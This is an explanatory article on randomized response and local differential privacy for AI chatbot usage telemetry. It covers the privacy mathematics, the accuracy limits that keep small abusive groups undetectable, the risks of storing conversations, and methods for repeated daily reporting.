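# Randomized response and local differential privacy for AI usage telemetry: what can be counted, and why abusive accounts cannot be flagged

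## Counting how people use AI without reading what they write

Local differential privacy (LDP) lets a company collect statistics from a large group of people while learning very little about any one of them. Each person's device adds random noise to its answer before sending it. The company can learn little from one noisy answer, but because the noise follows known probabilities, it can correct for the noise across many answers and estimate the totals. Chrome, Windows and Apple devices have used this method for telemetry, the data that software sends its maker about how people use it and how well it runs.

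AI developers could use the same kind of data to learn which topics people bring to a chatbot, which features they use, where the model fails, and what share of requests are harmful. A developer that learns that one account in a thousand asks for help with fraud will usually want to identify those accounts, but a method that conceals individual answers also conceals the answers from those accounts.

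*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), the paper that introduced Chrome's system, gives a browser maker's reasons for wanting telemetry. An operator needs to see how often people use a feature, how it performs and how it breaks. It also needs to measure abuse, for example by counting the browsers that had their settings hijacked in the last 24 hours and now send searches to a malicious site. Collecting this data directly harms users' privacy, but collecting nothing also harms users because the operator misses problems it could have fixed. The dilemma is sharper for a chatbot, since a browser setting is one line of text and a conversation may contain a medical history.

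### Why stored conversations are a liability

The obvious way to study conversations is to keep them. Once a company keeps them, other people can demand them or buy them.

In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The order came in a copyright suit over the use of The New York Times' articles to train language models. It covered even chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the company normally removes from its systems within 30 days. The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI said the following month that it would continue to store some user data dating from April to September. The order did not affect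 business customers whose contracts provide that OpenAI never logs their prompts or the replies, because there was nothing to preserve.

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January 2026, after the dispute over preserving logs in the same suit, a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' works. The court required the whole sample and considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting use of the data.

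Bankruptcy can also transfer users' conversations to a new owner. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and put its platform up for auction. Forty-two attorneys general objected. The auction included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged, and the buyer would not have to honor requests to delete any of this data.

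Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named a winning bidder that offered over $32 million and intends to keep the service running. It said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer, but confirmed that other users' information, including chat histories, will go to the new owner. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026.

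Removing names from logs can still leave people identifiable. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how matching "anonymized" medical data against public voter rolls identified the Massachusetts governor's records, and how matching Netflix data against the Internet Movie Database identified some subscribers. Totals can also reveal information about one person. If someone asks how many people in a database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people *not named X* carry it, the difference shows whether X does.

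### Warner's randomized response

LDP grew out of a problem in survey interviewing. Some people refuse to answer questions about anything embarrassing or illegal, and others lie, which distorts the results. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask them for less information. Group A is the people with the sensitive trait, and group B is everyone else. The interviewer hands each person a spinner that points to "A" with probability p and to "B" with probability 1 − p. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only yes or no, depending on whether it points to their own group. The interviewer never learns where the spinner stopped.

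Warner noted that a simpler instruction has the same statistical properties. Each respondent is told to make a statement about their group that is true with probability p and false otherwise. At p = 1 this is an ordinary survey, and at p = 1/2 the answers carry no information. Values in between give the interviewer some information and leave the respondent some deniability.

Two coin flips can replace the spinner. Suppose the question is whether someone asked a chatbot about a medical problem this week. The person flips a coin in secret. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. On average, half the answers are truthful and half of the rest match the truth by chance, so an answer is true 75% of the time. If Y is the share of yeses, the surveyor can estimate the true share as 2(Y − 0.25).

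The second coin makes both answers deniable. With only one coin, where heads means "say yes", a yes could come from the coin, but a no could only come from the person, so anyone who said no couldn't deny it.

Warner had to rely on people to follow the instructions. Software removes most of that worry, though Erlingsson and colleagues warn that even a program can have trouble randomizing correctly.

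### What the guarantee promises

LDP puts a number on deniability. Write A for the randomizing procedure, x for a user's true value, and y for the report that comes out. The procedure A satisfies ε-LDP if, for every pair of possible true values x and x′ and every possible report y,

Pr[A(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) = y].

The inequality means that no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. The probabilities come only from the coin flips inside A. The inequality holds regardless of what the collector (the company that receives the reports) already knows or how much computing power it has.

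The two-coin survey fits this form. A person says yes with probability 0.75 if their true answer is yes, and 0.25 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for saying no is also 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. The one-coin version has no finite ε, because only people whose true answer is no ever say no.

By Bayes' rule, one report can multiply the collector's odds for one true value over another by at most e^ε. If the collector thinks there is a 10% chance that a user's true answer is yes, the odds are 1 to 9. A yes from the two-coin survey triples them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, so the collector still thinks no is more likely. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε, assuming a yes-or-no answer that is as truthful as ε permits.

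| ε | e^ε | Chance that the answer is true | Belief after a "yes", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 15.5% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A smaller ε means more privacy and less accurate statistics. The scale is exponential, so it is easy to misread. A system with ε = 8 satisfies the definition of local differential privacy, but only about three in 10,000 of its yes-or-no reports are false.

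The guarantee covers what a person's own data reveals, but not conclusions about the whole population that happen to apply to that person. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The result may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part, so they do not count it as a loss of privacy.

### Local and central

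Differential privacy began with a different arrangement, in which a trusted server holds everybody's true data. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017, the journal version of a 2006 paper), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe a server that computes the true answer to a question and adds random noise before replying. This is called central differential privacy. The inequality has the same form, but here it requires the published result to be almost as likely with any one person's data as without it.

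At the same ε, a central system gives much more accurate statistics than LDP. The central server adds noise once, to a total, while under LDP every user adds noise and all of it ends up in the sum.

With central differential privacy, the company's server still holds the true records, and a litigant or a bankruptcy buyer can seek them no matter how much noise the company adds to its published statistics. A company that uses local differential privacy (LDP) receives only answers that were randomized before collection, so it has no more accurate records to hand over. This is the main argument for using LDP to count users' conversations, and it has to be weighed against a large loss of accuracy.

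### Composition and post-processing

*Differential Privacy*, an introductory chapter by Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), lists composition and post-processing immunity among the basic properties of differential privacy. Most of what LDP can and cannot do for AI telemetry follows from these two properties.

Composition means that privacy losses add up across reports. If a user sends one report with parameter ε₁ and another with parameter ε₂, each with fresh noise, the pair has a parameter of at most ε₁ + ε₂, and some combinations reveal less. In the two-coin survey, a person whose true answer is yes says yes twice with probability 0.75², compared with 0.25² for a person whose true answer is no. The ratio is 9, and ln 9 is twice ln 3, the parameter for a single answer. This limit holds whether the reports answer the same question on two days or two questions on the same day, even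 if the collector chose the later question after seeing the earlier answer.

Microsoft Research's *Collecting telemetry data privately*, which describes a method for gathering app-usage statistics, applies the rule to continuous collection. With T independent reports, the guarantee weakens to T·ε, which is usually too weak to be reasonable at T = 100. A system therefore needs a privacy budget, which limits each user's total ε over a stated set of reports or period.

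Post-processing immunity means that no later computation on a report can weaken its guarantee, however fast the computer or sophisticated the model, as long as the computation does not use the user's true data. The collector computes its results from the report y. If each possible y is at most e^ε times as likely under x as under x′, the same bound holds for any group of y's, and so for any result that group leads to.

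Erlingsson and colleagues point out that an analyst can reanalyze old reports to answer new questions, or compare them across regions, with no further loss of privacy. A new report from the same user, however, adds to that user's total privacy loss under composition, because it contains new information drawn from the true value.

### Where the randomizer runs

In the standard setup, as Microsoft Research describes it, the user's device randomizes the data and sends the company only the result. This works well for the time a person spends in an app, because the device already has that number and the company has no other reason to see it.

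A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's servers, which have to process the prompt to answer it. Noise that the phone adds to a telemetry report cannot hide a question the phone has already sent to those servers in readable form. The developer can still run the randomizer on its own server, keep the noisy answer and discard the conversation, but the noise then protects only what the company keeps or passes to its analysts. This protection is still useful, since future litigants and buyers would find little beyond noisy answers. However, users have to trust the developer to apply the noise and discard the original, and they cannot check that it does either. The trust required is therefore closer to that of the central model, even though the mathematics is that of LDP.

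A company may also be unable to keep a promise to discard conversations. The 2025 order in the Times case stopped OpenAI from deleting chats that it had told users it would delete. Customers whose prompts OpenAI never logged were better off, which suggests that a server-side randomizer should process the conversation in memory and write only the noisy answer to disk.

Two arrangements come closer to the original setup. The first is to run the model on the user's phone or laptop. The conversation then never has to leave the device, and the randomizer can run alongside the model as it would for any other app, but the model must be small enough to run there. The second is to run the model in an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment. An enclave is hardware, usually in a data center, that runs published code on data its operator is not meant to be able to read. The user's device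 checks a signed statement of which code the enclave is running, then encrypts the prompt so that only that code can decrypt it. The model and the randomizer both run inside the enclave, and the developer's analysts receive only the noisy report.

In both arrangements, the developer never needs to see the prompt, but both still require some trust. On a device, the user trusts the app to send nothing else, which outsiders can partly test by watching its traffic. With an enclave, the user trusts the chip's maker and whoever has inspected the published code.

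### From a conversation to a small answer

Wherever the randomizer runs, it cannot usefully work on the full text of a conversation. The definition of local differential privacy covers every pair of possible true values, so any two conversations would have to produce a given report with nearly the same probability, and the report could preserve hardly anything of the text. A classifier, usually a language model, first has to reduce the conversation to a small answer, such as whether it is harmful or which of fifty topics it belongs to. The classifier has to run where the text is readable, so it belongs in the same place as the randomizer.

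Reducing each conversation to a topic does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The report depends on the conversation only through its topic, so two conversations on the same topic produce each possible report with the same probability, and for two on different topics those probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε. But the reduction limits what the developer can learn. Someone has to write the list of topics in advance, so a kind of misuse that nobody thought of will be counted under "other". The classifier's errors, such as labeling crime novelists as criminals, also carry over into the statistics, and correcting for the added noise does not remove them.

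Warner had already suggested extending the method beyond yes-or-no answers. To estimate how income is distributed across five classes, an interviewer could ask five separate randomized questions, one for each class. A more direct method for fifty topics is to report the true topic with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 49) and otherwise pick one of the other forty-nine at random. At ε = ln 3, the level of the two-coin survey, the device reports the true topic with probability 3/52 and each wrong topic with probability 1/52. The true topic is still three times as likely to be reported as any particular wrong one, but about 94 reports in 100 name a wrong topic.

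## Theory: what noisy answers reveal about a population

A collector can get useful totals even when 94 out of 100 reports have the wrong topic, by calculating how many false answers to expect and subtracting them. The arithmetic is simplest for a yes-or-no question.

### Correcting the count

Suppose that n accounts each answer one question once, and that the true answer is yes for a share f of them. Each device reports the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1). On average, the accounts whose true answer is yes send nfp yeses, and the rest send n(1 − f)q. Together they send

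nq + nf(p − q).

The collector would receive about nq yeses, all false, if nobody had the trait, and about np if everybody had it. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) describes this as compressing the true range, 0 to n, into the narrower range nq to np. To undo the compression, the collector subtracts nq from the number of yeses and divides the result by p − q. At ε = ln 3, where p is 0.75 and q is 0.25, this gives the two-coin formula, 2(Y − 0.25), for the share of people with the trait.

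The estimate is unbiased: if the devices flipped their coins again and again, the estimates would average out to the true count. Any single estimate will still miss, and the rescaling magnifies the miss. Each report has variance pq, so the number of yeses has variance npq. Dividing by p − q turns this into npq/(p − q)², which simplifies to n·e^ε/(e^ε − 1)². The square root, divided by n, is the standard error of the estimated share, which is the typical size of the miss:

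e^(ε/2) / ((e^ε − 1)√n).

The true share f does not appear in this formula, so the noise is the same size whether one account in a million has the trait or half of them do. It therefore matters far more when the trait is rare.

### One hundred million accounts

If a developer has 100 million accounts and each answers one question once at ε = ln 3, the standard error is 0.866 × √100,000,000, or about 8,660 accounts. About two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth and 95% within two.

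If 1% of the accounts use the chatbot for legal questions, the true count is one million, and the estimate will usually fall between 983,000 and 1,017,000, which is accurate enough for almost any product decision.

Now suppose that 10,000 accounts, or 1 in 10,000, use it for fraud. This number barely exceeds one standard error. If no account were committing fraud, noise alone would produce an estimate of 10,000 or more about one time in eight. With 10,000 real fraudsters, the estimate has the same chance of falling below zero. A ring of 100 accounts shifts the expected result by about a hundredth of a standard error, so the collector cannot detect it.

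The detection floor is the smallest share of users that an estimate can reliably tell from zero. It depends on how often the collector will accept being wrong. To limit false alarms to 5% of the time when nobody has the trait, the collector has to ignore any estimate below 1.645 standard errors, which is about 14,200 accounts. The estimate for a real group will exceed that threshold 95% of the time only if the group's size is another 1.645 standard errors above it. The floor is then about 28,500 accounts, or 1 in 3,500. The estimate for the 10,000 fraudsters would exceed the threshold less than a third of the time.

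| ε | Standard error (accounts) | Detection floor (accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,800 | 65,100 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 8,660 | 28,500 |
| 2 | 4,250 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 1,380 | 4,540 |
| 8 | 183 | 600 |

The ring of 100 stays hidden even at ε = 8, where a yes-or-no report is almost always true. With 100 million accounts, there are still about 33,500 false yeses, and that number varies by about 183 from one collection to the next, more than the ring's 100 accounts.

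Adding users makes estimates of shares more precise but makes a group of fixed size harder to detect. The standard error of a share shrinks as 1/√n, so a developer with about 800 million accounts could reliably detect a use found in 1 in 10,000 accounts. But the standard error of the number of accounts grows as √n. At 400 million accounts it is 17,300, and the same ring of 100 accounts is twice as hard to detect as before.

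### Choosing among a hundred topics

The same correction works for a list of d categories. The fifty-topic example used a method known as k-ary randomized response. The collector counts the reports that name a category, subtracts the expected false ones and rescales. For a rare category, the variance of the estimated share is about

(d − 2 + e^ε) / (n(e^ε − 1)²),

which grows with the number of categories, because a longer list leaves a smaller chance that the device reports the truth. With 100 topics, ε = 1 and one million users, the standard error is about 0.58 percentage points. The average topic has a share of only 1%.

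Wang and colleagues found a better method for long lists, called optimized unary encoding. The device writes 100 bits, with a 1 for its own topic and a 0 for every other, and randomizes each bit separately. It keeps the 1 with probability 1/2 and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 27% at ε = 1. A typical report therefore contains about 27 ones, and half the time the true topic is not among them.

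The privacy guarantee holds because the true lists of any two users differ in at most two positions. The 1 is kept or changed to 0 with equal probability, so it reveals nothing by itself. All of ε goes toward keeping the zeros accurate, which is useful because there are 99 of them and false 1s can hide a rare topic. The variance falls to 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²), regardless of the list's length. In the example, the standard error drops from 0.58 to 0.19 percentage points.

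The simpler method is still better for short lists. Wang and colleagues put the crossover at 3e^ε + 2 categories, or about ten at ε = 1. They also describe a version that uses hashing to make the message much shorter with the same accuracy.

A long list also raises the detection floor because 100 topics give the collector 100 chances to mistake noise for a real topic, so each one needs a stricter threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of categories. At a 5% rate and 100 topics, an estimate has to exceed 3.29 standard errors, which is 0.63% of users with optimized unary encoding and 1.92% with k-ary response. A topic of average size would usually be detected with optimized unary encoding but missed with k-ary response.

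They applied the threshold to about eight million clicks on a Hungarian news site with 41,270 pages. At ε = 4, which is weak protection for one report, their hashing method reliably identified nearly 200 of the pages. The method Chrome used at the time identified 75.

Better encoding can't improve these figures much further. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026) derives the smallest total squared error possible for unbiased estimates under LDP. For 100 topics, ε = 1 and one million users, the formula gives an error of about 0.190 percentage points per topic, compared with 0.192 for optimized unary encoding.

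### An average from one bit per person

Many useful statistics are quantities, such as the number of messages a person sends in a day. Microsoft Research's method estimates the average from a single bit per user. The collector first sets a cap m and treats any larger value as m. A device with value x then sends a 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

and a 0 otherwise. The probability rises in a straight line from q for someone who sent no messages to p for someone at the cap, so the ratio between any two users never exceeds e^ε.

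At ε = ln 3 with a cap of 200 messages, someone who sent 40 messages reports a 1 with probability 0.35. The collector learns very little about that person from the single bit. To estimate the average, the collector takes the share of ones, Y, and computes 2m(Y − 0.25), which is the yes-or-no formula multiplied by the cap, m.

Microsoft Research's error bound for this estimate is proportional to m/√n, the cap divided by the square root of the number of users. With one million users and a cap of 200, the estimate falls within about 0.54 messages of the true average at least 95% of the time. Raising the cap to 2,000 widens the margin to 5.4 messages, which could be as large as the average. A low cap keeps the noise small but pulls the average down, because a person who sent 1,000 messages is counted as having sent 200. The collector has to choose the cap without seeing the data.

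### Finding common phrases without a list

Some answers come from a vocabulary too large to list, such as web addresses, error messages or phrases that people paste into prompts. Even strings of six lowercase letters have 309 million possibilities. Counting every possibility separately takes too much communication and computation to be practical, as *Federated Heavy Hitter Analytics with Local Differential Privacy* (2024) explains. Researchers instead look only for the most common items, called heavy hitters.

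*Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification* (Wang, Li and Jha, 2017) describes how to find common items by building them up from their prefixes. The collector divides users into groups, and each group reports a prefix of a different length. For six-letter strings, the first group could report the first two letters, which have only 676 possible values. If 20 pairs turn out to be common, the collector combines each with every possible next pair and looks for only those 13,520 candidates in the second group's four-letter prefixes. It then extends the common four-letter prefixes in the same way, using full strings from the third group. The collector never has to examine the hundreds of millions of strings with rare beginnings.

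Each group contains only some of the users, so the estimates are noisier. With three equal groups, the standard error of a share rises by a factor of √3, or about 73%. The same devices can instead answer in several rounds, as in *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* (2023), where the server sends out the surviving prefixes each round and asks for longer ones. Each round adds to the user's total ε.

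Another family of methods uses hashing, which assigns items to numbered bins so that two common items rarely share one. *Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters* (2017) describes a simple version in which users are divided into groups, one for each bit of an item's binary code. Each user reports their item's bin and the bit assigned to their group. If a bin contains one common item, that item's bits outnumber the others at each position, and the collector can read off the code. *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (Bassily and Smith, 2015) has each user encode the item with an error-correcting code before adding noise, so that the collector can recover it even if some positions are wrong.

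All of these methods work only when the item is common. They could find a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) that a million people had pasted from a forum, but not one that a few hundred people shared privately.

### Several questions, and how the answers combine

A developer will usually want to ask more than one question. It could ask every user all of them and divide ε among the answers, or ask each user one question with the full ε. Ren, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *LDP-IDS*, report that dividing the users generally works better. With ten yes-or-no questions and a total ε of ln 3, dividing the users makes the error in each estimated share about 3.2 times as large as if every user answered a single question with the full ε. Dividing ε makes it about 10.5 times as large. Having a tenth as many users answer each question multiplies the error by √10, while dividing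 ε by ten multiplies it by about ten, because the error is roughly proportional to 1/ε when ε is small.

When the collector divides the users among questions, nobody answers two, so the collector cannot tell how answers to different questions are related. A developer that wants to know which topics are popular in which countries needs a cross-tabulation, which counts every combination. Fifty topics and fifty countries make 2,500 cells, so with ten million users the average cell holds 4,000 people. At ε = ln 3, optimized unary encoding has a standard error of about 5,480 people per cell, which is larger than the average cell. Because any of the 2,500 cells could produce a false alarm, the collector can trust that a cell isn't empty only if its estimate is at least about 22,500 people.

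The table becomes much more useful if the country is not treated as private. A developer often already knows the country from the user's account or IP address and can attach it to the report without noise, although LDP then protects only the topic. The developer can analyze each country separately, so noise from users elsewhere no longer affects the estimate. In a country of average size, with 200,000 users, the standard error for a topic falls to about 775 people, compared with an average cell of 4,000.

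When both answers are private, devices can also randomize them separately. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (Fanti, Pihur and Erlingsson, 2015) gives a way to estimate the table from such pairs of reports. The collector starts by assuming that every combination is equally common. For each pair of noisy answers, it calculates how likely each combination of true answers is under that assumption, then averages these probabilities over all users to get a better table. It repeats the calculation with each new table until the table stops changing. The total privacy loss from the two reports can be as large as the sum of their ε values, and the method cannot recover information that the noise removed.

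Fanti and colleagues warn that dropping all but the most common categories badly biases the table, so the collector has to estimate how the combined "other" category behaves and include it in the calculation.

They also use combinations to discover strings that nobody listed in advance. Each device sends noisy versions of several fragments of its string, and the collector works out which fragments often occur together. This could reveal the name of a popular new program, but not a new kind of fraud that users describe in many different ways, because no single string would be common.

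With stored conversations, an analyst who hears of a new scam in June can search January's logs for it. With LDP reports, the analyst has only the answers to the questions asked in January. If the classifier placed the scam under "other", no later analysis can separate it from the rest of that category. The developer can add a category for the scam and start collecting, but the new data won't show how the scam began.

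### Why better local methods cannot close the gap

A central system needs very little noise for a yes-or-no count. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) explains that one person can change the count by at most 1. The server can therefore satisfy central differential privacy by adding one random number from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, at a scale of 1/ε. At ε = ln 3, the standard error is about 1.3 accounts and the error exceeds five accounts fewer than one time in 200, so the ring of 100 would stand out clearly. The local error of 8,660 accounts is nearly 7,000 times the central standard error.

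Beimel and colleagues proved that this gap exists for every local method in which each user sends one message, not just randomized response, because the error is always at least a constant times √n/ε. Letting the collector ask follow-up questions hardly helps, because the number of rounds would have to grow almost as fast as √n to bring the error down to a constant. *Pure Differentially Private Summation from Anonymous Messages* (2020) credits *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2012) with a √n lower bound that holds even if the privacy guarantee may fail with a very small probability.

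*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) proves a bound that helps explain the √n. Suppose a collector wants to tell apart two possible populations, one with no abusive accounts and one in which a share δ of accounts is abusive. With true answers, a single yes would rule out the first population, but under LDP a yes can come from anyone. The bound is that, for small ε, each report provides at most about ε²δ² units of information for telling the two apart, ignoring constant factors. The total from n independent reports is then at most about nε²δ². The collector needs a total of around 1 to decide reliably, so δ must be at least about 1/(ε√n), or √n/ε accounts in a population of n.

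When ε is below 1, the noise reduces the effective sample size from n to at most about ε²n. At ε = 0.1, 100 million noisy reports are about as informative as one million true answers. For many problems that involve d quantities at once, the effective sample size falls further, to about ε²n/d.

Smith and Bassily extended the bound to long lists. The error for any one category need not depend on the length of the list, d, but the largest error among all the categories does. They showed that this largest error in an estimated share is at least of the order of √(log d/(ε²n)), even if only one item is common. Going from 100 categories to a million raises this bound by only about 73%. A central system can avoid the dependence on d if it accepts a very small probability of failure and the most common item is slightly ahead of the next.

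There are two ways to avoid these bounds. One is to stop the collector from knowing who sent which report. In *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (2018), an intermediary that users must trust shuffles the reports before the collector sees them, which brings the error close to that of central differential privacy.

The other is to let users coordinate their noise. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026), in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*, proved that the error for a sum can get arbitrarily close to the central error if devices draw related random numbers instead of independent ones. Earlier methods with Gaussian noise illustrate the principle. One device adds a large secret number to its value, and its partner subtracts the same number from its own. Each report looks random, but the secret numbers cancel in the total, leaving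 only a little noise.

The collector must not learn the shared numbers, or it could subtract them and recover the individual values. Pathegama and colleagues leave open how to generate the correlated noise efficiently and securely, and their numerical test covers two users. A telemetry system would have to generate this noise for millions of phones, some of which go offline before they report. If phones share numbers in pairs, each missing phone leaves its partner's number uncancelled in the total.

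### When the classifier is wrong

For a rare category, the classifier's mistakes can be a larger problem than the privacy noise.

In the example of 100 million accounts, 10,000 commit fraud. If the classifier catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 9,000 fraudsters and 999,900 innocent accounts. Even with no privacy noise, the developer would count 1,008,900 fraudsters, about a hundred times the true number. With the noise at ε = ln 3, the developer would measure that wrong total to within about 1%. For correct flags to outnumber false ones, the classifier would have to flag fewer than about one innocent account in 11,000.

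If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them in the same way as for the privacy noise. Let t be the share of real cases the classifier catches and u the share of other accounts it wrongly flags. The flagged share is then u + f(t − u), so the developer subtracts u and divides by t − u to recover the true share f. Here the flagged share is 1.0089%, and (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89 gives the true figure of 1 in 10,000. Dividing by 0.89 also increases the privacy noise slightly, from 8,660 accounts to about 9,730.

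The corrected estimate is vulnerable to error in u, the false-positive rate. The developer sets a randomizer's probabilities and knows them exactly, but it has to measure a classifier's error rates. If the true false-positive rate is 1.01% and the developer believes it is 1%, the corrected estimate is about 21,200 fraudsters instead of 10,000. If the true rate is 0.99%, the estimate falls below zero. Adding users does not reduce this error, because the wrong rate shifts every estimate in the same direction.

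To measure a false positive rate of about 1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, someone would have to test the classifier on about 990,000 innocent accounts. This means reading conversations, which the system was meant to make unnecessary. The developer could use volunteers, its own staff or invented conversations instead, but the classifier may make different mistakes on them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the volunteers' accounts and 2% of the public's, the corrected count will include more than a million people who did nothing wrong.

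## Theory: reporting day after day

One round of answers gives a developer a snapshot. To see whether a use is growing, or whether a new safeguard has reduced it, the developer has to ask again, usually every day. Each answer with fresh noise adds its ε to the user's total, and over a few weeks the total grows large enough to undo the protection.

Suppose a device answers the same yes-or-no question for 100 days at ε = ln 3, and the true answer is always yes. About 75 of its reports will be yes and 25 no. Each yes triples the collector's odds that the truth is yes, and each no cuts them to a third, so the 25 noes cancel 25 of the yeses. The remaining 50 yeses multiply the odds by 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, so a collector that started with even odds would be almost certain of the true answer. After 30 days, the odds would typically have grown by a factor of 3^15, or about 14 million.

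A longer list of answers slows this down but does not prevent it. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) describes the general averaging attack, in which the attacker picks the value that the most reports support. If a user's topic stayed the same for a year of daily reports, k-ary randomized response with fifty topics and ε = ln 3 would report it about 21 times and each wrong topic about seven times.

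### Storing the noisy answer

The usual defense is memoization. The device randomizes its answer once, stores the result and sends that same result every day. If a device whose true answer is yes draws a no, it reports no for as long as its true answer stays yes. The collector learns no more from a hundred identical reports than from the first one, so the user's total privacy loss stays at ln 3. The designs for Chrome and Windows used memoization, while Apple's did not.

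Memoization also stops the collector from reducing its error by averaging daily estimates, because the stored answers produce the same error every day. If the noise were fresh each day, the average of 30 daily estimates of a stable share would be about 5.5 times as accurate as a single day's estimate.

The protection weakens when the true answer changes, because the device needs a stored answer for each possible truth. For a yes-or-no question, it draws one answer to send on "yes" days and another to send on "no" days. At ε = ln 3, the two draws match on 37.5% of devices, and those devices send the same report every day. On the other 62.5%, the report changes whenever the true answer changes. The collector then sees either the user's true history or its exact reverse, with 9 to 1 odds that it is the true one.

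Microsoft Research acknowledges that memoization strictly violates differential privacy. A user whose value never changes never sends a changed report, so the collector can tell that user from one whose value keeps changing, however small ε is. Microsoft Research considers the leak limited, because a changed report shows only that the value changed, not what it was before or after. Arcolezi and Palamidessi (2022), in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy*, are more concerned, because an observer may be able to exploit patterns in the changes. If a user's reports about medical questions change on the day of a known hospital visit, the timing reveals a good deal about the user. RAPPOR makes such changes harder to detect by adding a second layer of fresh noise to the stored answer.

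Memoization suits a browser's home page, which may stay the same for years. But a person may ask a chatbot about tax on Monday, a rash on Tuesday and a cover letter on Wednesday. Each new topic needs a new randomized answer, so the total privacy loss grows with the number of different topics the person raises. With fifty topics at ε = ln 3 each, the total is up to 22 for someone who raises twenty of them and up to 55 for someone who raises all fifty.

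Arcolezi and Palamidessi reduce this loss by grouping topics so that each device stores fewer noisy answers. Each device picks a random hash function once, uses it to sort all the topics into a few bins, and stores one noisy answer per bin. With two bins, the total privacy loss from the stored answers is at most 2ε, however many topics the user raises. Each report carries less information, because about half of the wrong topics share a bin with the true one. But the bins differ between devices, so the collector can still estimate the totals across many users.

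Counts have a similar problem. Someone who sends 38 messages one day and 41 the next would need a new stored answer for a trivial change. Microsoft Research's solution rounds the count before looking up the stored answer, using a random cutoff that each device draws once. On a scale from 0 to 100, a device with a cutoff of 63 treats any lower count as 0 and any higher one as 100. A count of 40 has a 40% chance of being rounded up, so the average over many users stays correct. A count that varies between 38 and 42 crosses the cutoff on only about 4% of devices.

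*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (2018) describes a method that tracks changes in the population instead. Devices send noisy votes on whether the last estimate is out of date, and the collector makes a new one only when the votes indicate that it is. The error then depends on how often the population's statistic changes significantly, not on how often the collector checks. Good accuracy requires that those changes be fairly infrequent and that each user's data come from one of a limited number of changing distributions. Chatbot use, which can shift with weekdays, school terms and new features, may not meet either condition.

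### An event, a window or a whole history

If reports continue indefinitely, the developer has to decide what ε should cover. Event-level privacy covers one report at a time. It hides whether a user asked about a medical problem on Tuesday, but it does not limit what a month of reports reveals together. User-level privacy covers everything a user ever reports, so the device has to divide one ε among all future days. With ten million users and a lifetime ε of 1, an even split over one year gives a daily standard error of about 11.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and an even split over ten years gives more than 100 points.

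Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (2014), proposed w-event privacy, which protects events within any w consecutive time steps. It is a compromise between event-level privacy, where w is 1, and user-level privacy, where the window covers the whole stream. Their examples of what a window could hide include a hospital stay and a run of related topics that a person discusses.

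Their version is central, and Ren and colleagues adapted it to the local model. Take two possible histories, V and V′, for one user. They are w-neighboring if all the days on which they differ fit within w consecutive days. A randomizing procedure M satisfies w-event ε-LDP if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

Pr[M(V) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(V′) ∈ O].

With w = 30, the reports are almost as likely if the user spent three weeks asking about a cancer diagnosis as if they had asked about recipes, provided the rest of their history is the same.

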